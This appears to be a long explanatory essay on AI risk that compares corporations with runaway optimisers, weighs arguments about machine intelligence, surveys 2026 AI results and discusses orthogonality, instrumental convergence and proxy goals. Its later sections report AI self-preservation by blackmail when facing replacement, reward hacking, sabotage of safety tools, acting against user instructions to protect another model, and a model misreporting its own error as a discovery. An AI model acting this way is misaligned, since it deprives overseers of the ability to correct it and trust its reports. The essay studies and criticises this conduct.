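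*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how this changed. Bridbord and Hanson were junior officials at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), assigned to draft the first health limits on lead in petrol mainly because nobody else was available. A lobbyist for a lead company offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and the industry sent a delegation to tell the head of the agency that lead was an essential mineral for growth. An environmental group then went to court, and in October 1973 the judges gave the agency 30 days to decide. The agency issued the rule that December, 48 years after Henderson's warning. Critics had feared that as many as 50 refineries would close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one that did, a small, old one.

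Luck helped too, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet limits on other pollutants. Most new American cars would soon have needed unleaded petrol anyway. Other countries moved more slowly, and in 2021 Algeria became the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half of the world's people had enough lead in their blood to prompt action by today's standards. The EPA estimated in a 1985 study, cited by Type Investigations (2000), that lead had been killing up to 5,000 Americans a year through heart disease. Lead also damages children's brains. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of almost 3 points. Between the late 1970s and about 2000,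 the share of young American children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98%.

These are two of the worst cases on record, so we can't judge from them how often companies behave like this. Companies sometimes act quickly. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, and within about a week its maker had recalled some 31 million bottles. But those deaths were sudden and easy to trace to the product, so delay would probably have destroyed the brand. Smoking takes decades to cause cancer, and nobody can tell which of a child's difficulties at school came from leaded petrol. Companies seem most likely to keep doing harm when the harm is slow, spread over many people and hard to trace.

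### Are companies already runaway machines?

In December 2017 two science fiction writers argued that companies are already the runaway machines that people fear AI will become. One of them, Charles Stross (2018), called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of his talk at a hackers' conference. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Stross argued that every company needs revenue, whatever its purpose, because without it the company goes bankrupt or a bigger one takes it over. Its employees are replaceable, and even a chief executive who damages the business has to leave.

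Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought that such a machine would lack insight, as companies do, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He admitted that the people who run companies presumably have insight, but he argued that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, a description that fits the tobacco executives of 1954.

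The law doesn't oblige companies to put shareholders' returns above everything else, though people who make this comparison sometimes say it does. Stross himself calls that claim a "lie". American courts give directors wide discretion, and the US Supreme Court observed in 2014 that corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. British law requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, but also to consider its employees, the community and the environment.

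However, any firm in the river example that stopped alone would lose money, whatever the law said about its directors' duties. The point about the law matters more for a very profitable company with weak rivals. Such a company can afford restraint, and its directors can't excuse themselves by saying the law forbids it.

Markets have no aims, so a market doesn't look for a way around a tax on dumping, as a machine with a single goal might. Individual companies sometimes do, as the lead industry's lobbying shows, which makes this objection stronger for markets than for companies. But Stross grants that companies also have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge, and that regulation often restrains them. He gives the example of cars, which are far safer than they were in the 1950s because the law required it.

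Companies and markets have also made people much better off. The World Bank estimates that almost 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty in the four decades after market reforms began in 1978, though government policy also contributed. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American companies kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. So companies do not generally work against people, but they can still do terrible harm in particular cases. Leaded petrol, for example, was in use throughout the period that Nordhaus studied.

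A narrower claim still holds, which is that an organisation made up of ordinary people can do great harm for decades even though some of them know about it. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, accepts this. In its example, Facebook's employees all know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

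Chiang went further and suggested that fears of superintelligent AI reveal more about Silicon Valley than about any real threat. Slate Star Codex replied that this doesn't follow, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't show that nobody will build such a plant. That seems right, and if anything, the comparison between companies and AI slightly strengthens the case for worrying about AI, because it shows that a capable system can do harm its makers never intended.

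### The economic alignment problem

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that if an economic system is not aligned with human wellbeing and environmental sustainability, the AI that people build within it probably won't be either. They blame the pursuit of endless growth for this misalignment. They want both economies and AI systems to "satisfice", or meet several needs well enough without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They would also turn the leading AI laboratories into non-profit bodies.

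Commercial pressure affects how companies build AI, but growth and profit are probably not the root of the problem. Soviet planners had no shareholders, but they still destroyed most of the Aral Sea by diverting its rivers to grow cotton. They were trying to meet production targets, and the people who lived by the sea had little say.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how such targets go wrong. A person joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The software measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each measure leaves out more of what the person wanted. Edelman and colleagues suggest higher taxes on what they call "human-antagonistic economic activity", such as addictive products and manipulative social media. Governments already do this with cigarettes,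 but it would be much harder with social media, because the same app may be good for one user and bad for another. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tax would need a measure of human flourishing that companies couldn't manipulate.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) combines the problem of owners and managers with that of externalities. In its economic model, an AI agent takes the manager's place. A firm's owners let the agent decide how to use their computing capacity, and it uses some for things they didn't authorise, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. The owners lose useful work, so they have a reason to prevent this. But if the agent also harms other firms, its owners bear only part of the loss and may do too little to prevent it.

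Edelman and colleagues also suggest that companies and governments would neglect people more if they didn't need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They worry that this need will weaken if AI can do the work, and point to states that live on oil revenue, which have often neglected their citizens. Norway is an important exception. It has earned a fortune from oil and looks after its people well, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969.

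## Whether machines can exceed human ability

A machine might think faster than people do, whereas a company can't think faster than the people in it. AISafety.info lists several advantages that computers could have over brains. Human brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain. Anyone who has trained an AI system can copy it, and the computing power that trained it can run many copies at once. It would also be surprising if the first species clever enough to build computers were about as clever as anything can be, since evolution doesn't plan ahead.

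This suggests that machines could in principle exceed human ability. It doesn't show how to build such a machine, and some philosophers and scientists have argued that nobody ever could.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He showed how to write a statement G that in effect means "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

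Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued that every computer is a formal system of this kind. For any such machine there is then a statement that the machine can't prove but that we can see is true, so no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed his own version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in four steps:

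1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only true things. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel statement, so F didn't capture my reasoning after all.

Step 2 is the weak point, because people don't know that their reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed obviously true to him, until Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Without step 2, I can know only that G is true if I am consistent, and a machine can prove the same about itself.

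People also have blind spots of this kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't make them cleverer than him. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's result to the language models behind chatbots, accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if it is a finite system.

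Even if Lucas were right, a machine could still be better than people at everything except recognising that its own Gödel statement is true. His argument therefore gives little reason to worry less about what such a machine might do.

### Know-how and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs at the time followed explicit rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus thought that people mostly rely on know-how they can't put into rules, and that much of it comes from having a body and living among other people. A chess master, for example, usually sees a good move before calculating anything. Dreyfus observed in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess.

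Dreyfus was much more right about the rules. Researchers spent decades trying to write common sense down as explicit statements, with little success. Today's AI systems instead learn from enormous numbers of examples. Nobody can write down the rules they follow, which is quite close to how he described human expertise. His argument therefore worked against building AI from explicit rules, but engineers found another way to build it.

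In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body interacting with their surroundings, and that such systems keep changing in ways no mathematical model can accurately predict. Because computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can match human intelligence, whatever AI method it uses.

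Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that no one can predict what a particular brain will do next week. But their conclusion follows only if a machine has to imitate the brain to match what the brain achieves. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without modelling their brains. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would never master human conversation. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was which. They picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been instructed to play a character. Five minutes is short, but nothing in Landgrebe and Smith's argument would lead us to expect a machine to manage even that.

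### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that nobody can create human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour, because the computation is intractable. This means that the time it needs grows so fast with the size of the problem that computers could finish only the smallest cases.

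They imagine a learner that receives pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person did in it. The learner must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that usually does better than guessing. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of acceptable ones in situation *s*, the program must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* measures the size of the problem and ε(*n*) is a small margin that mustn't shrink too quickly as *n* grows. For example, if 2 out of 10 behaviours are acceptable, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and a program that succeeds 21% of the time might be good enough. The learner doesn't even have to find such a program every time.

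The proof shows that anyone who could solve this learning problem efficiently could also efficiently distinguish data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. Computer scientists already know that this second problem is intractable.

The proof's key assumption is that the human behaviour supplying its examples could follow any pattern at all, including patterns as hard to decipher as a well-encrypted message. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) objects that nothing justifies this assumption. Real behaviour is highly structured. For example, people who ask what time it is usually get a time in reply. A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" to show that the patterns in human behaviour are among the hard ones. It would also have to account for the way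 any real learning system tries some kinds of pattern before others, and might be good at exactly the kinds that people produce.

The theorem is about how difficulty grows with size, so no single success can contradict it. But its bar for success is so low that, if it described the problem AI companies face, their systems should hardly do better than random guessing at predicting what people write, and in fact they do far better.

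*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses similar limits on finding proofs. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that any method for deciding whether statements only about adding whole numbers are true must sometimes take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. This limits mathematicians as much as machines, so it doesn't show which will find more proofs.

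### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in the same year that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. This argument has the same weakness as the intractability proof, because we face only some of the possible problems. Those problems have a lot in common, so a method that suits them can be better than another at all the work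 people care about.

Kelly is right that a single number can mislead, because which model is "smarter" depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But on software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

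Comparing machines with humans doesn't always require a scale, though. A machine that was better than people at every task would come out ahead however we weighted the tasks. If it was better at only some, we would have to ask which abilities matter for the outcome we care about. Skill at writing poetry, for example, isn't needed to win a war.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He also created a series of puzzle tests to measure it. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games that come without instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a more powerful set of tools. A machine's measured ability can therefore depend heavily on the tools it is given.

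### Headroom

Some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raised this as a doubt about superhuman AI, which she defined as systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. If the best people are already close to the limit on most tasks that matter, even a far more intelligent machine would gain little from its extra intelligence.

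No machine can outplay a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because a careful adult can always avoid losing. Chess leaves much more room to surpass people. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600, though on separate lists that aren't strictly comparable. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 700 points gives 0.98, so Carlsen could expect about one point in 50 games, the equivalent of two draws.

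Forecasting is probably somewhere in between, because some uncertainty will remain however clever the forecaster is. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and no available information could improve on that estimate. A common score for forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. On average, a perfect forecaster who says 70% gets 0.21, and a good but imperfect one who says 60% gets 0.22. No machine could beat the imperfect forecaster by more than 0.01 on such questions, unless it found information that people had missed.

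Machines can also exceed people in speed and cost. A machine that translates a contract no better than a professional, but does it in ten seconds for a few pence, has exceeded the translator in ways that matter to most customers.

Until a machine outperforms people at a task, it is hard to know how much room there is for improvement. In 1990, experts had no way to know how much better than them a machine could play chess. This is a reason to look at what machines have done so far. Most of the important results come from the second half of 2026.

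### Famous problems in mathematics

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. It implies, for example, that the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10⁴⁰ is right to about 17 digits. Mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros are where Riemann expected, and Claude's attempt raised this to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). By October AI had proved a weaker version of the conjecture, which rules out zeros far from their expected position. Human experts worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering",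 according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full conjecture. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it came without a paper to explain it. The organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No mathematician had proved the conjecture before, and this proof was the joint work of one mathematician and a machine.

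OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October, had less human help. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, settles how well computers can find approximate solutions to many hard problems. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing any more is as hard as finding the perfect answer. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the AI had invented a completely new construction. This counters the expectation that AI would only recombine methods it had read about.

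In September, AI had solved another celebrated problem, about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version concerns fluids acted on by smooth forces. The AI proved that even then the flow can blow up in a finite time.

### Physics, medicine and forecasting

Famous problems are a biased sample, because we hear about the ones that AI solves. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI on more ordinary research. They asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of in their own areas, with definite answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and not already in print. They collected 50 problems, on topics from fluid flow to black holes, and did not discard those that AI could solve. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably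 longer.

Five AI systems tried every problem once without human hints, first with access to the web and then without it.

| System | Solved with the web | Solved without the web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web access cost $116, or about $2.30 per problem. The only problem the model missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five systems solved it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but after consulting the specialists, they found that the errors were in the human solutions.

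Nobody gave the same problems to a group of physicists, so there is no human score to compare with the 49. Some specialists had also used AI to work out their own answers. But Chandra and colleagues think that nobody could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and that the best systems now calculate as well as world experts even in specialised areas.

Calculating is only part of physics. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends known results by known methods. They say their impression is that AI systems have poor taste in problems, focus on details that people find dull, and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when they get stuck. This fits the fact that AI had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by itself.

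Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. An AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. The journal picks cases because they are unusual, and a real generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. On more typical emergency cases the gap was smaller but still large, at 80% against 47%. Diagnosis can therefore be much more accurate than a single generalist's, though the study doesn't measure how much more accurate it can be than a good hospital's.

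AI hasn't surpassed the best human forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025, but by spring 2026 the gap was already about this small. Two close rounds are not enough to tell whether both teams are near the limit of what anyone could predict or the programs' progress has paused for some other reason.

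### Work that people still do better

Most of these tasks have one right answer, and someone else chose the question. In October, Epoch AI instead tested six models on its own staff's work, using 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had one attempt at each task, with a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

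In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, which they counted as failure. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this result of its own error as an important discovery about those models. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style and produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a clean, simple one.

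*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

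A model can average 82% without fully succeeding at any task, because a piece of work often has to be right in every respect. Suppose a task has 20 requirements. A model that meets each one 95% of the time, independently, will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it will meet all 20 only 2% of the time. A modest improvement per requirement can therefore produce a sudden jump in the amount of work completed correctly.

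The result slightly overstates how badly models do, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, leaving only those they have not. It dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

Two other comparisons show similar results. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic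 difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of games, while top players win about 85%.

### Which doubts survive

The mathematical results show that machines can do original intellectual work at the highest level, so anyone who took Lucas, Dreyfus, or Landgrebe and Smith to have ruled this out was wrong. The results don't refute Lucas's argument itself, because proving Riemann's conjecture doesn't show that a machine can recognise its own Gödel statement. That argument fails because people can't be sure of their own consistency. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues' theorem may be correct about arbitrary patterns of behaviour without being an obstacle to AI.

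Kelly's objection looks stronger in some ways than it did in 2017. A system that can correct specialists' physics but can't tell a flaw in its own experiment from a discovery doesn't fit anywhere on a scale from stupid to clever. But this supports only the narrower claim that machines will overtake people at different times in different kinds of work. It gives no reason to expect that people will stay ahead forever in any of them.

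Grace's doubt has to be settled task by task. Machines clearly had a lot of room to surpass humans in mathematics and diagnosis, and may have little in forecasting. None of these studies measured how much room they have in persuading people, running an organisation or outmanoeuvring an opponent, skills that would matter more to a machine trying to gain power.

AI has also barely been tested against the most demanding human baseline, the combined ability of a whole society. Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors, and Epoch compared models with single employees. Only the famous mathematical problems compared AI with everyone who had tried to solve them, and even there the AI could draw on everything those people had published. A society can use the same AI systems, and no test so far has compared an AI system with a society that does.

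## Whether capable AI systems would have harmful aims

A machine could be capable enough to help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be harmless. People who expect capable machines to come into conflict with humans usually rely on three claims: that great capability is compatible with almost any goal, that most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and stay switched on, and that the goals people give machines tend to leave out things people care about.

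### Can a very capable machine have any goal?

In 2012, Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding ways to reach a goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program gives each position, the program will search for ways to lose as thoroughly as it used to search for ways to win.

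Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) accept that this may be true of intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. But they argue that a machine would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals, and that such a machine would seek ethical coherence and might give up a senseless goal. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) replies that people have often threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. That seems a good answer, since those people were as able to reflect as anyone else.

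The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. As the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has pointed out, our safety depends on the goals that future systems will have, and these depend on what their designers intend and how they train them. So the thesis means we can't assume that a machine would become good just by becoming more intelligent, but it gives us no reason to expect a machine with bad goals.

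### Reasons to gain resources and stay switched on

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. It would also need to stay switched on to prove anything, just as other systems would need to stay on to design drugs or sell shoes.

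A simple example shows why most goals might give a machine a reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose a machine can bring about any one of four outcomes, one of which is its own shutdown. If its preferences among the four are random, there is a 75% chance that it likes one of the other three best and so has a reason to stay on. With 99 other outcomes, the chance is 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved much more general results of this kind.

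The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis using decision theory and found support for only part of it. Even a machine with random desires will tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open. But Gallow found no general tendency towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results give at most weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), argues that the leading theorems have serious gaps. One is the large gap between finding power useful and seizing enough of it to disempower humanity. In the example of four outcomes, a machine might prefer to stay on but do nothing to prevent being switched off.

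Bales and colleagues add that Gallow's negative results assume that desires are random. The count above makes the same assumption. Developers don't choose goals at random. They may, for example, train a system to stop when told. But they mostly train systems to finish tasks, and money, access and time are useful for most tasks. Whether a system would seek them depends on how well its training also taught it when to stop.

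### Goals that leave something out

A machine could also do harm because its makers gave it a proxy goal that covers only part of what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this leads to disaster.

Suppose a household robot has ten hours a day to divide between cleaning an elderly man's house and keeping him company. The value of the day to him is the hours of cleaning multiplied by the hours of company. But the designers reward the robot only for cleaning, because that is easy to measure.

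| Hours of cleaning | Hours of company | Value to the man |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot starts with two hours of cleaning, its early changes make the man better off, and the designers may think the reward is working well. But the robot has no reason to stop at five hours. It ends up cleaning all day, and the man has a spotless house but never has anyone to talk to.

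In the general version, a person cares about *L* things, and a machine maximises a measure that includes only some of them. The person's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each component of the state of the world *s*. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with each component. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the machine will eventually push utility below any level *u* if two conditions hold:

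- For every *u*, the set of possible states with *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one of the things that the measure leaves out can become bad enough.

When a machine maximises only some of the things its designers care about, the total value eventually falls below where it started, whichever things they leave out and whatever method the machine uses. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a social media site care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, and this happens whichever two of these they reward.

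The theorem assumes that the machine optimises one fixed goal forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid its result. One is to make the machine leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that the robot could clean only in time it would otherwise waste. This is hard when nobody can list everything that matters. The other is to keep updating the goal, for example by switching the robot's reward from cleaning to company once it cleans for five hours. For this to work, the machine must not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and it must not stop them from changing its goal. A machine with a reason to preserve its present goal, as in Gallow's analysis, might stop them.

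Companies have the same trouble with sales targets, but they can explain to their staff what the target is for. AI developers often find out what they have rewarded by watching what the system does. Bales and colleagues describe a program that researchers trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program steered in circles, collecting points repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

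### Do machines lack the drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Evolution gave humans that urge, they wrote, because our ancestors lived in groups where rank helped them survive and have children, but nobody needs to build it into a machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the same point and added that being intelligent is different from wanting something.

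Pinker in effect accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that capability and goals are separate. If that is right, a highly intelligent machine need not have the goal of gaining power or of doing what is good for us. So the disagreement is about where its goals will come from.

In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, Stuart Russell replied that a machine doesn't need an instinct for survival to resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it while switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. LeCun answered that only incompetent designers would fail to keep a way to add new terms to the robot's goal when it misbehaved. LeCun's proposal is much the same as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second solution, and it works under the same conditions.

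Pinker also argues that people design AI systems and can make them safe, and that companies will want to, because a catastrophe would be bad for business. But "design" is a misleading word for how developers make today's systems. They reward behaviour in training and then see what the system has learned, which may not be what they intended. Bales and colleagues describe a program that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. Shields protected it from the monsters, so it also learned to collect shields, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

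Language models also learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about survival and power. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, and that other developers' models behaved similarly. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If that is right, the model picked up something like a survival drive from human writing, without having evolved one.

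Other unwanted behaviour has come from the training itself. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. It then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

LeCun and Pinker are therefore right that intelligence doesn't entail a desire for power. But they were too confident that a machine would have only the motives its designers chose. Anthropic says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail in these tests, so developers can remove such behaviour once they know about it. They may not find all of it, though. Anthropic has since described cases in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

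### From thermostats to maximisers

Grace doubts that useful machines will pursue their goals hard enough to be dangerous. She imagines a spectrum of machines that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. At the far end is a machine that does whatever would best keep your room at 68°F, including upgrading your house, paying for research, influencing your culture and building a vast mining empire. Economists would call this machine a utility maximiser, because it always takes the action with the highest expected score by a single standard.

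A machine can be useful without single-mindedly pursuing a goal. Grace suggests that a robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation, with no tendency to look for strange new ways of keeping it tidy. Customers also wouldn't want a machine that builds mining empires, and Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to those who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she adds that customers will still want machines somewhat more single-minded than is good for everybody, because some of the side effects will fall on other people.

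In 2022 Grace thought that demand might be mostly for systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. Companies now sell AI agents that work on a task for hours, which is evidence against that possibility. But these agents are still a long way from the far end of her spectrum.

Grace also argues that a machine's values could differ slightly from ours without causing a disaster, since people's values differ from one another's. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a machine had all our values except our dislike of boredom, he wrote, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks terrible, but that programs trained on photographs of faces produce faces with noses and with small errors throughout.

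Suppose the household robot's designers include both cleaning and company in its goal, but give cleaning 60% of the weight when the right share is 50%. The robot then maximises cleaning^0.6 × company^0.4, so it cleans for six hours and keeps the man company for four. This gives him a value of 24 instead of the best possible 25, whereas leaving out company altogether reduced the value to zero.

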